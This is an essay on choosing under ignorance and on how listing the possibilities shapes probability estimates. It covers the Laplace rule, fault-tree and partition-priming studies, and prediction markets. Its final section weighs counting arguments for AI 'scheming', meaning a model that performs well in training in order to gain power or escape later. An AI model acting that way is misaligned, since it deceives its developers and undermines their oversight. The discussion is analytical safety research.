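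The thousand observations don't change the probability that the next raven is black. Suppose ravens can be any of ten colours, and the list has one state for each possible sequence of colours for 1,001 ravens. You first give each of these 10¹⁰⁰¹ sequences the same probability. Seeing 1,000 black ravens rules out all but ten sequences, which differ only in the colour of the last raven. These ten are still equally probable, and only one ends with a black raven, so deal A has a 1/10 chance of winning. It would have the same chance if the first 1,000 ravens had been white.

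A defender could reply that the Laplace rule, as Gustafsson states it, applies only to states for which the chooser has no probabilities, and that someone who has seen 1,000 black ravens does have a probability for the next one. This reply avoids the bad advice only if that probability comes from something other than equal weights on every sequence. Schwarz also doubts that his own example is well defined. There may be infinitely many ways to be black as well as non-black, and then it is unclear what the rule recommends.

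### Neutral evidence

Schwarz finds a proposal by the philosopher Roger White more promising. On White's view, two propositions should get equal probability if and only if the evidence is neutral between them. Evidence of a thousand black ravens is not neutral between a black raven and a white one, so White's principle doesn't give the two colours equal probability.

Schwarz sketches how to turn White's principle into a decision rule, which White himself was not proposing. Following David Lewis, Schwarz takes the states to be hypotheses about how the outcomes depend on the chooser's acts. The chooser then divides these hypotheses until the evidence is neutral between all the parts. For example, if the evidence supports a black raven 99 times as strongly as a non-black one, the chooser divides the black possibility into 99 parts, each as well supported as the whole non-black possibility. Deal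 A then wins in 99 of the 100 states.

This is sensible advice, but the chooser had to know that the evidence was 99 times as strong before he listed the states. The number of states only reflects a probability judgement he had already made. This supports Schwarz's doubt that such a rule is really a rule for choosing under ignorance.

If the chooser can make such judgements, duplicates are harmless, because the copies share the original state's probability. A problem arises when a grower has so little evidence that a wet summer seems on a par with a dry one and also with each part of a dry one. No probabilities can satisfy all three comparisons. Norton responds by giving up probabilities, while White's principle can hold only if one of the comparisons is mistaken.

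*Rival formalizations of a decision problem* also suggests weighting possibilities by simplicity instead of counting them. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, gives a prior probability to any finite stream of observations. Its defender concedes that these probabilities depend on a choice of language and that no computer can calculate them exactly. A critic adds that Julia Roberts's location should not depend on how we spell it. Choosing a language could therefore be as arbitrary as choosing a list of states.

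### Equal weights on outcomes

The chooser could instead average the distinct outcomes of each act. In Peterson's example, staying can yield 0 or 10, for an average of 5, and going to Paris can yield 5 or 6, for an average of 5.5. Neither average changes if the photographer lists twenty American cities instead of one.

As Gustafsson showed, this rule violates strong dominance by ranking some acts equal to acts that dominate them. It can also rank a dominated act higher. Suppose photographs taken in New York lose value, so that staying now yields 0, 10 and 9. Staying is now worse in one state and better in none, but the average of its distinct outcomes has risen from 5 to about 6.3, which puts it above going to Paris. Even an act that is worse in every state can rank higher. Under this rule, the photographer would prefer the new version of staying to the old version with an extra $500 in every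 city, which yields 0.5, 10.5 and 10.5 and scores 5.5.

The rule ignores duplicates only if outcomes of equal utility count as one. If a photograph taken in Los Angeles and one taken in New York counted as different outcomes with the same utility, staying would have three outcomes and the number of cities would matter, as before.

### Using a set of distributions

De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of Models versus Models of Symmetry*, attribute the problem to using a single distribution. They compare a coin you know is fair with one that might be fair, heavily loaded or two-headed. One bet wins a euro on heads and loses a euro on tails, and another does the reverse. You have a reason to be indifferent between the bets when the coin is fair, but with the unknown coin you only lack a reason to prefer either. A single distribution that treats heads and tails alike has to give each a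 probability of 1/2 in both cases, so it cannot represent this difference.

A set of probability distributions can represent ignorance of a coin's bias. The set might include every probability of heads from 0 to 1. Eva (2019) notes in *Principles of Indifference* that several authors have used such sets to try to rescue the principle of indifference from its paradoxes.

Someone who is completely ignorant of the states' probabilities can use the set of all probability distributions over the listed states. They can then rank each act by its lowest expected utility in the set. That value comes from the distribution that puts all the probability on the act's worst state, so it equals the utility of the act's worst outcome. The ranking is therefore the same as maximin's, and duplicating a state doesn't change it.

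The chooser might prefer a smaller set of distributions that still treats all the listed states alike, but such a set will depend on the list. De Cooman and Miranda cite the statistician Peter Walley's result that, for a finite list, only the set of all distributions satisfies both symmetry and an "embedding principle". This principle requires that the lowest probability of an event not depend on which other possibilities are listed.

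If a list has n states and the set treats them alike, no state can have a guaranteed probability above 1/n. The embedding principle requires a state's guarantee to stay the same on longer lists, where 1/n gets arbitrarily close to 0, so the guarantee must be 0. A similar argument gives a guarantee of 0 to any group of states short of the whole list. All the states except one therefore have a joint guarantee of 0, so the set must contain a distribution that gives the remaining state a probability of 1. This holds for each state in turn, and mixing these distributions produces all the others.

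A chooser with some information can use a narrower set of probabilities. Suppose a forecast puts the probability p of a wet summer between 0.3 and 0.6. Rice yields 8 in a wet summer and 2 in a dry one, so its expected utility is 2 + 6p. Millet yields 1 in a wet summer and 7 in a dry one, so its expected utility is 7 − 6p. The lowest expected utilities are 3.8 for rice, at p = 0.3, and 3.4 for millet, at p = 0.6.

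If the grower splits the dry summer in two, he can carry his set over to the longer list. A wet summer keeps its probability range of 0.3 to 0.6, and the two parts of the dry summer share the remaining probability in any way. Neither crop's yield depends on that division, so each crop's lowest value stays the same.

But suppose the grower had based the range on the list of states instead of a forecast, by allowing a wet summer a probability between 60 and 120 per cent of an equal share. With two states, an equal share is 1/2, so the range is still 0.3 to 0.6. With three, an equal share is 1/3, so the range becomes 0.2 to 0.4.

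| List and set | Probability of a wet summer | Lowest value for rice | Lowest value for millet | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 0.3 to 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 | Rice |
| Dry summer split, set carried over | 0.3 to 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 | Rice |
| Dry summer split, set rebuilt | 0.2 to 0.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 | Millet |
| All distributions, either list | 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 | Rice |

Copying the range along with the column is a different mistake. The original dry summer had a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. If each copy kept that range, their combined probability would be at least 0.8, which leaves too little for a wet summer. No distribution would satisfy all the limits, so the grower would at least notice the error.

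Instead of ranking acts by their lowest expected utility, the grower could use De Cooman and Miranda's stricter test. Under this test, one act is preferable to another if it dominates the other or if the lowest expected value of its utility minus the other's is above 0. Rice minus millet has an expected value of 12p − 5, which runs from −1.4 to 2.2 over the original range. The grower is therefore undecided before the split, and he stays undecided after it if he carries the original set over. With the rebuilt set, the expected difference runs from −2.6 to −0.2, so he prefers millet. If he used the set of all distributions, he would prefer one crop to the other only when it dominated.

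Whether a set of distributions avoids the problem of counting also depends on what the set represents. Someone may think there is a single correct distribution and use the set only to record doubts about which one it is. De Cooman and Miranda point out that, on this view, if the evidence is symmetrical, the correct distribution should be too, so every distribution in the set must be symmetrical. When the symmetry covers all the states on a finite list, the only distribution left gives each state the same probability, which again depends on the number of states.

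### A procedure for choosing and recording a partition

Since none of these proposals supplies a correct list for every problem, a chooser who uses a count-sensitive rule should at least be able to show where the list came from. The following procedure keeps the choice of states separate from the choice of act:

1. Write down the available acts, along with any that may soon become available, and note which facts would change their outcomes.
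2. Record any probabilities or ranges that come from evidence, before dividing the states further. When a state is split, its parts share its probability.
3. If the rule gives equal weight to the remaining states, state the reason for treating them alike. A known random process, such as a shuffle, is a good reason. If the only reason is that nothing favours one state over another, also rank the acts with a set of distributions or a rule that ignores duplicates.
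4. Settle the list before calculating any scores, and record whether duplicates were merged before or after the probabilities were assigned.
5. Duplicate each state in turn, try any other list that seems equally reasonable, and calculate the probability at which the verdict changes.
6. If the list or the set of available acts changes later, carry the old probabilities over. Change them only because of new evidence, and record what it was.

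The photographer might record that he listed three cities, gave each a probability of 1/3 because the rumour favoured none of them, and decided to stay. He should add that he would go to Paris if its probability were above 4/9, as it would be if he listed only Paris and America and gave each 1/2.

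## Asking people and language models for probabilities

Expected utility passes the duplication test as long as the probabilities don't depend on the list of states. But people often estimate probabilities from a list of states, and the list can influence their estimates. If it does, duplicating a state can change the verdict even though the rule is invariant.

### Why a car fails to start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this influence with a question about why a car might not start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. College students saw a tree with six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused, and their estimates had to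 sum to 100. Two other groups saw the same tree with three of the named branches removed.

If the estimates did not depend on the list, the share of the removed branches would move to "all other problems". The table gives the average estimates as percentages, with the number of students in brackets.

| Cause | Full tree (93) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
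| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other problems" should have been | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The branches missing from the first pruned tree had a share of 39 per cent on the full tree. "All other problems" rose by only 6.2 points, about a sixth of that share. Most of the rest went to the three causes still listed.

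Suppose a driver uses these averages to choose between two ways of dealing with a starting failure. A portable charger helps only with the battery, while a repair service covers everything except the battery, fuel system and engine. Starting, ignition, mischief and "all other problems" are then duplicate states, because the service works in all four and the charger in none. With the full tree, the service has a 46.8 per cent chance of helping and the charger 26.4 per cent, so the driver should choose the service. With the first pruned tree, the service has a 14.0 per cent chance and the charger 43.2 per cent, so the driver should choose the charger. Merging the four duplicates reverses the verdict of expected utility because the estimate for the merged state is lower than the sum of the estimates for its parts.

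In a second experiment with similar results, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people assigned a branch more total probability when it was split into two separate branches.

The students' estimates may have been reasonable. The instructions described the named branches as "major deficiencies", so someone who knew little about cars could take the list as evidence that any causes the tree left out were minor. But the instructions also warned that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

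Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, had less need to learn from the diagram. Slovic and colleagues report that 13 of them saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned one. Their estimate for "all other problems" was 6.0 per cent with the full tree and 21.5 per cent with the pruned one, when it should have risen to 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, but the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved only 16 per cent. This comparison is rough because the groups of mechanics were so small.

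Later work also suggests that knowledge helps. In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by a pruned tree, though they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

### The pull towards an equal share

A question can also suggest a partition without listing the possibilities. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, compared two ways of asking about next week's weather. "What is the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day?" suggests two possibilities, that it will be or that it won't. "What is the probability that the hottest day will be Sunday?" suggests seven, one for each day. Splitting the probability equally gives Sunday 1/2 under the first wording and 1/7 under the second. They call this equal share the ignorance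 prior and found that people's estimates were biased towards it. Partition dependence means that judged probabilities tend to change with the partition.

*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) summarises the original results and repeats four of the studies. In the first of these, 94 people answered three questions of this kind. With the many-fold wording, 49 per cent of answers matched the equal share of 1/n, compared with 19 per cent with the two-fold wording. A second study, with 42 people, tested whether the many-fold wording simply lowers estimates. Participants estimated the probability that the hottest day would be a weekday, which covers five of the seven days, and the many-fold wording raised the average estimate from 61 to 72 per cent.

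Ding and Feldman recruited 603 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one wording for all the questions. The table gives their results, with the two-fold wording first in each pair. The effect size is the difference measured in standard deviations.

| Event | Equal shares (%) | Average estimates (%) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50 and 14 | 31.9 and 26.7 | 0.25 |
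| Michigan wins a lacrosse scoring title | 50 and 14 | 27.7 and 25.1 | 0.15 |
| IBM rises more than any other Dow Jones stock | 50 and 3 | 19.8 and 18.0 | 0.08 |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 50 and 71 | 56.8 and 66.9 | 0.48 |
| A job applicant, K.T., gets an offer | 50 and 10 | 59.9 and 47.5 | 0.40 |

All five differences are in the predicted direction but smaller than in the original studies. The evidence for the lacrosse question depends on the statistical test, and neither main test supports an effect for IBM. Ding and Feldman consider the replication mostly successful, but FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, records the result as mixed.

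Each participant answered every question, which may partly explain the IBM result. Among those who saw the IBM question first, the averages were 21.9 and 13.9 per cent, and one of the two tests met the stricter threshold Ding and Feldman set for this analysis.

Unlike the other questions, the one about K.T. gave participants useful information. They read part of a recommendation letter and knew that the company would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants. Someone who answers 10 per cent is using a known frequency, not just counting possibilities. The wording still changed the average by about 12 points.

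*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgements as a mixture of a person's support for an event and an equal-share term. Let s be the probability that the evidence supports, and suppose the event takes up k of the n entries on the list. A simple version of the model is

judged probability = (1 − λ)s + λ(k/n),

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull towards an equal share. If λ is 0, the list has no influence and expected utility passes the duplication test. If λ is 1, the judge is following the Laplace rule.

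Most people fall somewhere in between. Suppose the grower's evidence supports a probability of 1/2 for a dry summer. On the two-state list, he gives it 1/2 whatever λ is. If he enters it twice, its total probability becomes (1 − λ)/2 + 2λ/3 = 1/2 + λ/6. Millet becomes the better crop when that total exceeds 7/12, so the extra entry raises his estimate whenever λ is above 0 but changes his choice only if λ is above 1/2.

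In this model, expertise would reduce the bias by lowering λ. Ding and Feldman cite work by Fox and Clemen and by See and colleagues on how expertise and confidence affect ignorance priors. But they also cite an experiment in which how the experimenters grouped job applicants affected the choices of experienced human-resources staff. When the applicants were grouped by nationality, for example, the staff chose people from a wider range of nationalities.

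### When the parts exceed the whole

In the fault-tree study, the estimates had to sum to 100, so one cause could gain only at the expense of another. When people judge events separately, the estimates for the parts can add up to more than the estimate for the whole. *Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method* (2013) writes this excess as

*Decision Principles* formula: φ(A₁) + … + φ(Aₙ) − φ(A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ),

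where φ is the judged probability of an event and the events A₁ to Aₙ exclude each other. The excess typically grows with the number of parts.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this pattern in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) summarises their explanation as "unpacking", in which mentioning an event's components draws attention to them and makes the event seem more probable. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) gives an example from Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky, in which people judged death from murder to be more probable when the question described it as murder by a stranger or an acquaintance.

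*Surprisingly Rational* instead attributes such biases to random noise in reasoning that otherwise follows probability theory. A simple model shows how noise could make the parts exceed the whole. Suppose someone estimates a probability by recalling past cases and misclassifies each with probability d. An event with a true probability of p then gets an average estimate of

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d.

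Each estimate includes an extra d, so the estimates for n parts include nd in total, while a single estimate of the whole includes d once. The estimates for the parts therefore add up to (n − 1)d more than the estimate for the whole. If d, the chance of error, is 5 per cent and there are four parts, the excess is 15 percentage points.

In this model, the estimates for an event and its negation still sum to 1 on average. The murder example is harder to explain with this model, because people made a single estimate under either description. Simple misclassification would affect both estimates equally, whereas a shift of attention could raise only the estimate for the more detailed description.

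### Prices in prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens, and the price can serve as a probability. We might expect better-informed traders to correct the errors of others. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, looked for partition dependence in four sets of market data.

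The Journalist's Resource describes the first, a laboratory experiment in which 192 people traded on financial, sports and weather events. The researchers divided the possible values of each quantity into four intervals. They merged the two lowest intervals for one group of traders and the two highest for another, so each market had three contracts. If traders assigned equal probability to each contract, the two lowest intervals together would get 1/3 in the first group and 2/3 in the second.

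The second set came from a several-week game in which 456 players bet on wins in the NBA playoffs and goals in the football World Cup. The other two came from existing markets, one for contracts on economic statistics and one for horse races. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, the racing data covered nine years and the economic contracts attracted well-informed traders at major financial institutions.

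Sonnemann and colleagues found clear evidence of partition dependence in both experiments. For the existing markets, they claim only that prices were consistent with it, because nobody had randomly assigned the partitions. They acknowledge that a specialised theory might explain any one of the four results, but argue that no alternative explains all four.

The laboratory design also suggests why trading may not remove the bias. Each group saw only one partition, so traders could not compare prices across the two markets. A trader with access to both could have bought the low intervals where they were cheap and sold them where they were expensive.

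### Splitting events in choices

A partition that changes people's estimates should also change their choices. Fox and Rottenstreich tested this by offering 144 people either $10 for certain or $50 if a particular stock rose more than any of the other 29 in the Dow Jones index. Of those given the two-fold wording, 23 per cent took the bet, compared with 11 per cent of those given the many-fold wording. The difference was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test. In Ding and Feldman's replication, the figures were 21 and 24 per cent, a small difference in the opposite direction. Their participants' choices were hypothetical, whereas Fox and Rottenstreich paid some participants according to what they chose.

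Other choice experiments tell people the probabilities, so nobody has to estimate them. In 1993 the economists Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported that an event that yields a prize can carry more weight when the experimenter describes it as two events. Steven Humphrey reported further evidence of this event-splitting effect in 1995. In these experiments the probabilities of the two parts add up to the original probability, as the duplication test requires, but some people's preferences change.

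Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, predicts the effect. The theory replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p), which is typically larger than p when p is small. Suppose that w(0.1) = 0.15 and w(0.2) = 0.25, and take the value of a prize to be its amount in dollars. A 20 per cent chance of $100 is then worth 0.25 × 100 = 25. The same gamble described as two separate 10 per cent chances of $100 is worth 0.15 × 100 + 0.15 × 100 = 30. Someone choosing between the gamble and a certain $27 would take the $27 under the first description and the gamble under the second.

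These weights can also lead to a worse choice. If the two 10 per cent chances yielded $99 and $98, the gamble would be worth 29.55, which is still more than the 25 for a single 20 per cent chance of $100. The original theory included an editing stage in which people may combine identical outcomes and reject options they see are dominated. Event-splitting effects suggest that people don't always combine identical outcomes.

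Rank-dependent theories, such as the 1992 version of prospect theory, avoid the problem by applying w to cumulative probabilities. With outcomes ranked from best to worst, each outcome's weight is w of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w of the chance of doing better. In the example, the first $100 gets a weight of w(0.1) = 0.15 and the second gets w(0.2) − w(0.1) = 0.10. The w(0.1) terms cancel when the weights are added, leaving 0.25, the same as for the undivided chance. The intermediate terms cancel for any w and any number of parts, so a rank-dependent theory rules out event-splitting effects. This makes it a more coherent rule for choosing, but a less accurate description of people who show the effect.

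Splitting can also make choices more consistent. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum showed in 2004 that some well-known violations of expected utility become much less common when the two gambles being compared are divided into the same number of branches with matching probabilities. The person choosing can then see which parts are the same.

### Tests on language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a language model directly for partition dependence or the unpacking effect, though the literature is large and one may exist. Two papers from 2026 deal with related effects.

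*Judged in Company* (2026) studies language models judging several items in a single prompt. On harm-judgement and grading tasks, regrouping the items at random changed 11 to 22 per cent of the decisions made by each of the five main models. Renaming labels or rewording the instructions changed at most 8.4 per cent. For star ratings, which were less ambiguous, regrouping changed only 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. These results show that a model's judgement of one item can depend on what else is in the prompt, though they concern verdicts on separate items rather than probabilities for a list of states.

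The order of the questions matters too. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and a Claude model estimated the probability of a hypothesis before and after seeing evidence, and the likelihood of the evidence if the hypothesis was true. Asking for the likelihood first instead of last substantially changed both models' probability estimates. But Claude's initial probabilities changed little, with medians of 93 and 95, and GPT-4o's moved in the opposite direction. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

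A direct test could follow the fault-tree study by showing a model the full tree in some sessions and a pruned tree in others, then checking whether "all other problems" gained the probability previously given to the missing branches. The comparisons in *Judged in Company* would be useful because a model's estimates might change just as much when the researcher merely rewords the question. A subject other than cars would be better, since a model may have learned about the original experiment from its training data.

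### Reducing the influence of the list

One precaution is to ask for the total before showing any list. The second fault-tree experiment supports this, since people who saw fewer causes gave a lower estimate for starting failures as a whole. If the parts then have to share the total, splitting one of them cannot raise the total. But asking whether an event will happen also suggests a partition, into two cases: it happens or it doesn't. In Ding and Feldman's replication, people given the two-fold wording gave Sunday an average of 32 per cent, further from 1/7 than the average under the other wording. None of these experiments tested whether asking for the total first makes people's estimates more accurate.

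A second precaution is to ask about several partitions, preferably with different people or in separate sessions so that nobody repeats an earlier answer. The partitions should divide different parts of the range, because in the market experiment the low intervals got less probability when they were merged and more when the high intervals were merged. Averaging the two sets of estimates may cancel some of the bias, but the average still depends on which partitions the researcher included. Averaging may also fail for language models. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) concludes that asking for several estimates doesn't remove bias in every case.

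Checking that the parts sum to the whole can reveal unpacking, provided that people judge the whole separately. The check doesn't work if the instructions force the estimates to sum to 100, as they did in the fault-tree study. It can also miss partition dependence. Ding and Feldman asked for the probability that each event would happen and the probability that it wouldn't. The two generally summed to about 100 under either wording, even though the estimates differed between wordings.

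Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem. In two studies, *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that untrained people's lower and upper probabilities also depended on the partition. A grower who uses a set of distributions therefore needs to be as careful about its limits as about a single estimate.

The linear model gives another method for quantities such as rainfall. Suppose the grower judges the probability of less than 200 mm and then of less than 300 mm, and treats each question as having two possible outcomes. Both answers include the same λ/2 from the pull towards 1/2, so subtracting one from the other removes it. If λ is 0.4 and the evidence supports probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, he will answer 0.38 and 0.56. The difference is 0.18, which is 1 − λ times the 0.3 that the evidence supports for rainfall between 200 and 300 mm.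 The probabilities of other intervals between two such limits shrink by the same factor, so their relative sizes are correct. This works only if λ is the same for every question.

The remaining disagreement between estimates may not affect the decision. If different partitions put the probability of a dry summer between 50 and 57 per cent, the grower should plant rice, because millet is better only above 58 per cent. If the estimates run from 50 to 65 per cent, he needs better evidence about the weather before he can rely on either verdict.

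## Counting the ways an AI could become a schemer

One argument about AI scheming also derives a probability from the number of possibilities on a list. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines scheming as performing well in training in order to gain power later, for the AI itself or for other AIs.

Developers train an AI model by scoring its attempts at many tasks. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent then makes small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the score, or reward. A model with a goal that its developers would reject might still earn high reward, if behaving well helped it to keep that goal and gain power after training, and its scores would look like those of a model they could trust. Carlsmith puts the probability that standard training would produce a schemer at about 25 per cent, provided the model is goal-directed,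 somewhat better than humans and aware of how its developers are training it.

### The argument from the number of goals

Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. Four kinds of model would earn high reward. A "training saint" values collecting gold coins in the episode. A second kind values something that nearly always goes with the coins, and a third values the reward itself. The fourth, the schemer, wants something beyond the episode and collects coins to gain power.

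The first three kinds of model need fairly specific goals, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because power helps with most of them. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. The argument assumes that scheming would work as a strategy. Carlsmith writes in *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)* that much of the overall case for expecting schemers rests on some version of this argument.

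If "other things equal" means that each possibility is equally probable, the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we can think of nine goals that would lead a model to scheme.

| States on the list | Probability of a schemer with equal weights |
|---|---|
| Schemer, non-schemer | 1/2 |
| The four kinds of model | 1/4 |
| Non-schemer, and schemers with each of nine goals | 9/10 |
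| Three kinds of non-schemer, and schemers with each of nine goals | 3/4 |

This can change a decision. Suppose a developer has trained a model and must either deploy it or replace it with a simpler one known to be safe. Deploying is worth 10 if the model is not a schemer and 0 if it is, while replacing it is worth 4 either way. On the first list deploying averages 5, so under the Laplace rule the developer should deploy. On the third list it averages only 1, so the developer should replace the model. Replacing becomes the better choice once the probability that the model is a schemer passes 60 per cent.

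The nine goals in this table are duplicate states, because whichever goal the model has, deploying it is worth 0 and replacing it is worth 4. Naming the goals gives the developer no reason to think a schemer more likely, so the probabilities of the nine entries should add up to the probability "schemer" had before.

The nine schemer states would not be duplicates if their goals led to different outcomes. For example, a schemer with one of the goals might keep doing useful work after gaining power, which would make deploying it worth 9. The developer would then need a separate column for that goal. If schemers keep a total probability of 1/2, divided equally among the nine goals, deploying is worth 10 × 1/2 + 9 × 1/18 = 5.5 instead of 5. The new outcome justifies that increase, but it does not justify raising the probability of a schemer to 9/10. A new act could also separate the goals. If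 the developer could set a trap that tempted only a model with one particular goal, it would work in one of the nine states and fail in the other eight.

The number of goals might still be evidence, as the number of chests was for Filomeno's Indiana Jones, if training could arrive at each goal separately. But goals are harder to count than chests. "Build more computers" could be one goal, or a separate goal for each country where the computers might be located. Carlsmith notes that the space of possible goals is not well defined and seems infinite, so the argument needs a measure of how much of that space each kind of model takes up, which the word "count" only loosely describes.

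### Why don't networks just memorise?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the argument misapplies the principle of indifference. A die lands on each side equally often because people make dice to do so, whereas nobody has designed training to choose evenly among goals. They illustrated the problem with a parallel argument about neural networks, the kind of program being trained. A network that generalises must give the right answers to new problems, while one that only memorises its training data can give any answers to them. By this reasoning, there are more ways to memorise than to generalise, so training should produce networks that memorise.

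One of their examples is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 problems. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums. If every function that gets the 992 problems right were equally likely, the network would be equally likely to give any of the 19,999 answers to a new problem and would be right about once in 20,000 attempts, but such networks do in fact generalise.

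Training can also reach bad networks. By rewarding failure on problems outside the training data, researchers have produced networks that score almost perfectly on the training data but no better than chance on new problems. In one such experiment, ordinary training on the same data reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new problems.

Belrose and Pope concluded that the probability that scheming arises spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The parallel argument removes a reason for a high probability, but it does not establish a figure that low, because someone who rejects equal weights could still think schemers likely on other grounds. Belrose and Pope support their figure with further claims, including that networks tend towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on noticing a subtle sign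 that it could escape.

The two estimates would lead to different decisions at high stakes. If replacing the model were worth 9.5 instead of 4, the developer should replace it whenever the probability of a schemer exceeded 5 per cent. Carlsmith's 25 per cent is above that threshold, as are the probabilities from all four lists in the table, but 0.1 per cent is below it.

One could defend the counting argument by counting goals instead of functions. Michael Huemer suggests that when one variable explains another, we should apply indifference only to the first, which is more fundamental. If a model had a separate "slot" for its goal, and that goal explained its behaviour, the goal would be the more fundamental variable. Belrose and Pope argue that models are unlikely to have such a slot, since it would be wasteful to keep a model ready to pursue any goal. On their view, a goal is a summary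 of patterns in behaviour. Carlsmith answered that people do seem to have goals that explain what they do, as when someone books a flight to New York because he wants to go there. Even if models have slots, though, training may not fill them with every possible goal equally often.

### The strict and hazy versions

Belrose and Pope's parallel most closely fits a version of the argument that Carlsmith had already declined to endorse. He calls it the strict counting argument, and it goes directly from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer". Carlsmith points out that this treats every individual model as equally likely, although the kinds of model differ in ways that could affect training. He compares it to guessing where Bob ate without knowing whether he prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may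 go to a Mexican restaurant anyway.

By the same mistaken reasoning, nobody could build a car, because almost no arrangement of car parts works. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, finds this mistake in creationist arguments that evolution could not have produced a working protein because hardly any of the possible amino acid sequences function. The counts may be right, but neither cars nor proteins come from drawing an arrangement at random.

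Carlsmith also calculates how much selection would overcome a large count. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of remaining goals. A hundred steps that favour non-schemers would then cancel the advantage, and he has heard that training a very large model may take more than a million steps. But both kinds of model are assumed to do well in training, so even a million steps would leave the ratio unchanged unless some other difference led training to favour non-schemers. Carlsmith thinks there may be such a difference, because a schemer has to work out why good behaviour serves its goal and keep checking for chances to escape, which could reduce its reward.

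Carlsmith does accept what he calls the hazy argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He contrasts this with a model behaving well so that the laboratory's staff get pay rises, which would require a very particular goal. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and suspects that it may persuade him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

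Belrose and Pope replied that an equally hazy argument can be made for memorising, and that its conclusion is also false. Carlsmith accepts the parallel but not what they infer from it. He thinks it may have been reasonable to take memorising seriously before anyone had tested networks, and that the tests refuted the argument only for memorising. Similarly, if Bob plays golf in a town with ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, we learn that he likes golf, but not much about where he eats. A schemer also pursues the same goal on new tasks as in training, so it is unclear in what sense it has failed to generalise.

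This is a fair defence of taking scheming seriously, but the hazy argument still has the problem of duplicates. It resembles the judgements in the previous section that mix evidence with a tendency to assign equal probabilities. If the number of goals raises the probability of a schemer at all, then splitting one goal into two raises it a little more, unless there is a reason to count goals one way rather than another.

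### Weighting by how training selects

Other defenders of counting arguments replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings instead of functions. Training adjusts parameters, and many different settings can produce the same function.

Suppose a program is stored in 1,000 bits. Memorising the training data uses 600 bits and leaves 400 free, so 2⁴⁰⁰ settings of the bits memorise. A general rule that gives the same answers on the training data uses 100 bits and leaves 900 free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings follow the rule. Settings that generalise are therefore 2⁵⁰⁰ times as numerous as settings that memorise, even though vastly more functions fail to generalise than succeed.

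Counting settings could favour schemers or non-schemers. Suppose that a non-schemer needs one exact goal, written in 50 bits, while a schemer can have anything in those 50 bits but needs 60 other bits for its extra reasoning. There are 2⁵⁰ schemer goals for one non-schemer goal, but non-schemers still have 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many settings. If the extra reasoning took only 40 bits, schemers would have about 1,000 times as many. Nobody knows the corresponding figures for a real model. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs any advantage of a simpler goal, partly because both schemers and non-schemers need detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values. Belrose replied to the defenders that "more settings for schemers" is an empirical claim that could easily be false.

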